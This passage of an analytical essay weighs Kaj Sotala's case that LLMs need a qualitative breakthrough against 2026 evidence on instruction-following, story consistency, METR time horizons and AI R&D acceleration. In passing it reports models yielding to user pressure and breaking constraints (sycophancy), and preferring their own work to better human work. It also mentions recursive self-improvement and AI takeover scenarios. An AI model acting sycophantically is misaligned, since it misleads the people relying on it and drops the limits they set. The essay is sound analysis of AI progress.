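### From 70% to 30%

Sotala was initially about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. A longer chain of reasoning does not help a model that starts in the wrong direction, and Claude had "double-checked" its sliding-puzzle solution several times without finding the illegal move.

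A commenter answered that people have had a lifetime of feedback, and evolution before that, while the only plausible source of such feedback for LLMs was training in long reasoning, which was still at an early stage. Models were writing reasoning chains of 30,000 to 70,000 tokens, and the commenter expected longer chains to keep helping up to at least a million tokens. The commenter's test was whether Sotala's observations would still hold in late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026.

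Sotala first replied that he had tried Claude's extended thinking on fiction and seen no clear difference. He then considered the question from the opposite side, and noticed that doing so was itself a general habit that a model could learn. A coaching model could check its instructions one by one. A model writing fiction could keep asking whether anything in its draft was unrealistic, strange or inconsistent with what came before. Claude often recognized its mistakes once Sotala pointed them out, so it might only need to prompt itself. Developers could then train the model on the corrected answers to get things right the first time.

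Sotala concluded that longer reasoning might solve nearly all of the failures, and lowered his confidence to "something like 30% at most". This is a large concession, because he had argued in the essay that the failures call for a breakthrough, and he now thought an existing method would probably change that conclusion.

Self-checking only works if the check is sound. A later comment describes asking Claude Opus 4 whether a coach had kept to a maximum of ten sentences per message. Opus repeatedly reported messages with fewer than ten sentences as violations.

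### Following instructions in 2026

The coaching failure still occurs, at least in smaller models. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected instructions from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns, and tested whether 11 models still followed them after 50 turns. Ten of the models had open weights, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best.

| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
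|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | about 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell again, so the models could follow the instructions but did not keep following them.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on harder formatting rules, using only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight tries. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule on 48.4% of tasks. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

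Conversation length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is satisfying several rules at once. With three rules, most models' success rates were about a third of their rates with one. But, as with the longer puzzles, accumulating errors alone could explain this drop. If a model followed each rule 41% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all three 7% of the time, a sixth of its rate with one rule.

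*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) is the closest test of Sotala's complaint that models fail to apply what they know. Seven models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user urged them to make the work more novel or add a component. When asked in a separate request after each of the first five turns, the models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but many of their final proposals no longer met them.

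With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but wrote a noncompliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the cases that Opus flagged, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

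These results are evidence against forgetting as the explanation, and they suggest that better memory alone would not fix the failure. The user's requests also worked against the constraints, so the failure is partly sycophancy. Adherence fell less when the user just wrote "Continue". Kruthof also tried something close to the self-check Sotala proposes, stopping twice to have the model review the brief, which helped some models but not others. By the Opus judge's scores, GPT-5.4 followed the constraints about as well under pressure as without it, so the failure does not affect all LLMs equally.

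### Long fiction in 2026

Stories written by models still contain errors like the wandering item. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had each model write up to 2,000 stories, with a target length of 8,000 to 10,000 words per story, and used o4-mini to find contradictions. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged one error in every eleven stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one in every three. Errors were most common in factual details and timelines.

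Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, nearly fifty times GPT-5's rate in the earlier study. They counted errors the same way but used a different model as judge and fewer prompts. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the judge probably accounts for most of the gap. Neither study gives a reliable absolute error rate, but comparisons within each are still informative.

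Wan and Chen also tested a remedy much like the one Herd had in mind. After each chapter, the model updated a record of every character's location, knowledge and possessions, and it could search earlier chapters and correct mistakes. Compared with keeping a running summary, this reduced contradictions in 100,000-word stories by 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It did not help Luna in 10,000-word stories. In a separate test on DeepSeek, removing either the record or the ability to look back led to more errors.

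The method needed no new training, let alone a breakthrough, and a list of possessions is what the jacket scene lacked. However, most of the contradictions remained. The method's effect on Sotala's toddler character is unknown because both studies measure contradictions. A two-year-old who thinks like a six-year-old throughout the story does not contradict anything.

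## Individual failures against benchmark trends

Sotala infers a missing ability from particular mistakes. Most people who expect AGI soon instead measure successive models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is a careful example. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

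Forecasters who extrapolate benchmark trends can agree with Sotala about everything observed so far. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It covers only the tasks somebody thought to include, and surprising failures tend to occur on other tasks. Trend forecasters treat an odd failure as noise around a rising average, while Sotala sees the rising average mostly as a record of what developers have trained for.

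### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks and rates each by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself may take far less time than the expert.

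METR estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. Those two figures imply that *k* is 2/3, which fixes the rest of the curve:

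| Chance of success | Human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, not METR's measurements. Still, they suggest that a model with a 12-hour horizon would fail about one in a hundred tasks that take a person 44 seconds, so silly mistakes are compatible with the graph. METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If the whole curve shifts together, a tenfold rise in the horizon would move the 99% mark from 44 seconds to about seven minutes, and silly mistakes would become rarer without any breakthrough. But this reasoning only covers tasks like the ones METR tests, and Sotala's complaint is mostly about other tasks.

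METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put the recent rate at about ten times a year, after METR added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. It still takes the current rate to suggest a median of three years to AGI.

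Even people close to the data have guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a January forecast that the leading model's time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecast already looked much too conservative.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed their human completion times instead of measuring them. The newest models passed so much of the suite that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

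METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

### Limits that did not last

A commenter, who also wrote *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, warned Sotala that the history of predictions about what LLMs cannot do is "strewn with an unusually large number of skulls". The commenter's main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs. *LLM Generality* gives an older example. As late as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure LLM would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The commenter had also chosen the strongest concrete challenges to LLM generality they could find, and saw performance on them improve dramatically within four months.

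Roughly a decade ago, Sotala himself suggested that abstract mathematics might take AI particularly long to master. He has since declared that prediction falsified.

Sotala replied that the history can also be read in the skeptics' favor. For as long as LLMs have existed, people have called them fancy search engines, incapable of genuinely novel reasoning. One could say that each new model had proved them right, and that the people who kept announcing that the latest benchmark scores finally showed something more had been wrong. One of his acquaintances regularly tried LLMs on real work and kept finding the same kinds of failure.

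The two records conflict less than they seem to. The general claim survives partly because it doesn't name a task that developers could train models on. The difficulty of finding new failures would be a better indicator than either record. If people have to search longer and try more unusual problems with each generation of models, then the limit on the models' reasoning is receding, even if people always find a failure eventually.

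The randomized tests that the same commenter proposed would not solve this for long. They would be most informative the first time anyone ran them, because a company could then generate thousands of similar tests and train on those.

ARC-AGI-3 is a similar test. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments with no instructions or stated goal, so the model has to work out everything by trial and error. Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with 30.2%, and solved five tasks that no earlier model had solved. This is a real gain on unfamiliar problems, but there is still a lot of room for improvement.

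### The scaling crux

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala names as a crux that he would become more open to the idea that scaling could lead to AGI if it went back to improving generalization at its former rate. In April 2025 he thought this improvement had stalled, mainly because GPT-4.5, a very large model, had been a disappointment. He added in the comments that OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from its API. But he had no theoretical reason to expect the stall to last, and said the benefits could resume "tomorrow".

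The *LLM Generality* commenter doubted that there was a stall. The next tenfold increase in computing power takes longer to arrive because it costs so much, and OpenAI had lost many of its best researchers, so its models might be weak for their size. The commenter had never seen a numerical estimate that showed shrinking gains from each tenfold increase. Someone else pointed out that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Some of what a larger model has learned may show only after reasoning training, in which case GPT-4.5 was a poor test of scaling.

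Progress has since sped up, but it is unclear whether this satisfies the crux. Epoch AI attributes the speedup to reasoning models, while Sotala's remark concerned larger models without reasoning training. One could call that training a new method, or call the growing spending on it scaling. More fundamentally, neither Epoch AI's measures nor METR's horizon isolates generalization. A score can rise because a model transfers its skills better or because developers have trained it on more kinds of task. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to separating these causes, but one cannot tell from a single model's lead how much of the gain came from scale.

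### A bet on a score

Another LessWrong skeptic, Cole, agreed to a plainer test, betting against a user named Daniel on a measured score. Cole conceded in 2026 when the result for Claude Opus 4.6 came in. Cole had spent a couple of months expecting to lose but was still surprised by the number. By then Cole thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though only partly because of the score. Daniel was sad to have won and asked for the money to go to the charity GiveDirectly.

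Someone writing in the same feed had earlier suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion caused by overfitting to benchmarks, and had expected this to show in METR's measurements before they reached eight hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded eight hours, although the lower end of its confidence interval did not.

In a different thread, two people looked for a result that would change both their views. One was fairly sure that the length of coding task AI could handle would not improve by "16x or so" in two years. The other agreed that their own timelines would lengthen significantly if growth in task length faltered. Tenfold annual growth, if it lasted, would mean a hundredfold increase over two years. But the first person also expected real-world performance to fall further and further behind the benchmark, which a benchmark cannot test.

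Sotala made no such bet, and this one would not have suited his argument. He expected programming scores to rise, so an increase would not have required him to change his mind.

### Sotala's notes of 2026

On 27 April 2026 Sotala explained why he was unconvinced by *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. He was arguing against "very short" timelines, which he defined as one to three years. His view had basically not changed since his essay: LLMs kept improving at what developers could easily train them to do, and more data had made more everyday tasks familiar to them without removing any fundamental limit. He thought explosive self-improvement would require something like genuine causal reasoning, which LLMs had consistently failed to demonstrate.

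That month, by contrast, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He expected AIs to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little novel thinking. He and Sotala largely agree about where progress is fastest but disagree about how far it will lead.

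In November the same question came up about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks at the company, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if someone can say in advance what counts as success and easily check for it, such as passing a test suite.

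Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

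In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) nevertheless considered the central finding significant and noted that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, might be less than a year away.

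Sotala felt "a bit crazy" reading such reactions, because METR had explicitly warned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks and that recent models might be overfitting to the kinds of task in the index. Sotala argued that if superintelligence means outperforming people at any cognitive task, it has to handle ill-specified tasks too, since people can. Faster progress on well-specified tasks does not imply that anyone will soon know how to make AI handle ill-specified ones.

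A few months earlier, one commenter had given about a 10% chance that AI better than top human experts would arrive within 12 months, but now leaned towards 30% if development continued at full speed. New evidence had roughly doubled the estimate, and the rest of the increase came from the passage of time. The commenter gave more weight to results in mathematics and computer science than to METR's report, because designing better algorithms is central to any intelligence explosion. Before the report, the commenter could assume that an explosion was at least six to twelve months away because the pace of progress had not doubled, but could no longer assume this.

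Another commenter called the distinction "copium", or wishful thinking. The commenter said Sotala's position depends on three premises: that skill at ill-specified tasks is a different kind of thing, that five years of progress have barely improved it, and that faster AI research will not improve it much. The commenter doubted all three and asked for someone to argue for them. One person offered the example that LLMs, when asked to assess an article, seemed to apply rules of thumb about when to disagree, without a coherent picture of the world to test the article's claims against. This is an impression from use, much like the evidence in Sotala's essay.

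The most serious objection to Sotala's timeline is compatible with his distinction between well-specified problems and other problems. Much of AI research may itself be well-specified, since a training run either reaches a lower error or does not. AI that is good only at such work could still help find the missing breakthrough, so AGI could arrive soon even if it requires one. How much AI would help depends on the kind of breakthrough. Another participant distinguished improving a dataset from inventing a fundamentally new algorithm, and did not think AI could yet invent one.

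A doubling of speed is also hard to interpret without a theory of how progress unfolds. One skeptic argued that it signals an imminent explosion only under models that specify what a doubling means at each stage, and that those models deserved less trust because they had not predicted what the report found. A defender replied that a failed prediction counts against a model only if a rival model predicted the result better, and asked for one. The skeptic had none to offer, but thought people should be more uncertain about all the models.

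Sotala wrote that doubting that current methods will produce superintelligence "doesn't mean 'we're safe'". He saw no obvious acceleration towards an AI that takes over the world on its own, because that is an ill-specified task. But he thought progress on well-specified tasks could still help someone make a biological weapon, or lead to an AI accidentally bringing down critical infrastructure.

### The essay's prediction

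In April 2025, Sotala expected models to keep scoring higher on benchmarks and on mathematics, programming and logic tasks that computers can generate and check, but without "much in the way of novel results or generalizing outside those domains".

Sotala was right about the scores, but so was everyone who extrapolated the trends, so this is little reason to prefer his explanation to theirs. Novel results, such as those in mathematics, are a better test. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that three contained a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.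 Sotala's failures come without a total number of attempts, so they don't give a comparable rate.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). The paper constructs an operator that does not, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

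Whether these results refute Sotala's prediction depends on how much of it "outside those domains" applies to. If the phrase applies only to "generalizing", he predicted few novel results in any field, and he was wrong. If it applies to both halves of the prediction, he predicted few novel results outside mathematics, programming and logic, and these results do not contradict him. The second reading fits his reasoning better, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check.

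Even on that reading, the results count against the idea that LLMs only retrieve and fill in templates. His "zero evidence" rule is not a reason to dismiss them, since nobody had a solution to these problems to train on. A defender would have to say that stored patterns, combined with enough search, can produce an argument that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. That may be true, but then templates limit LLMs much less than the essay implied.

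METR's report also gives a reason to distrust the trend lines. AI was now resolving Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, but index scores in mathematics had not accelerated much and would have given little warning of this. METR suggested that real-world impact may jump when models cross some threshold of ability.

Outside the checkable domains, the prediction has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the staff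 standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. That gap is good evidence for Sotala's claim that benchmark scores can mislead.

METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

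Both tests measure how good the models are now, but Sotala's prediction was about change. An average of 65% on a research group's real work could be a plateau, or it could be well above what the models of April 2025 would have scored. Epoch AI's comparison covers only recent models, so it can't show which is true.
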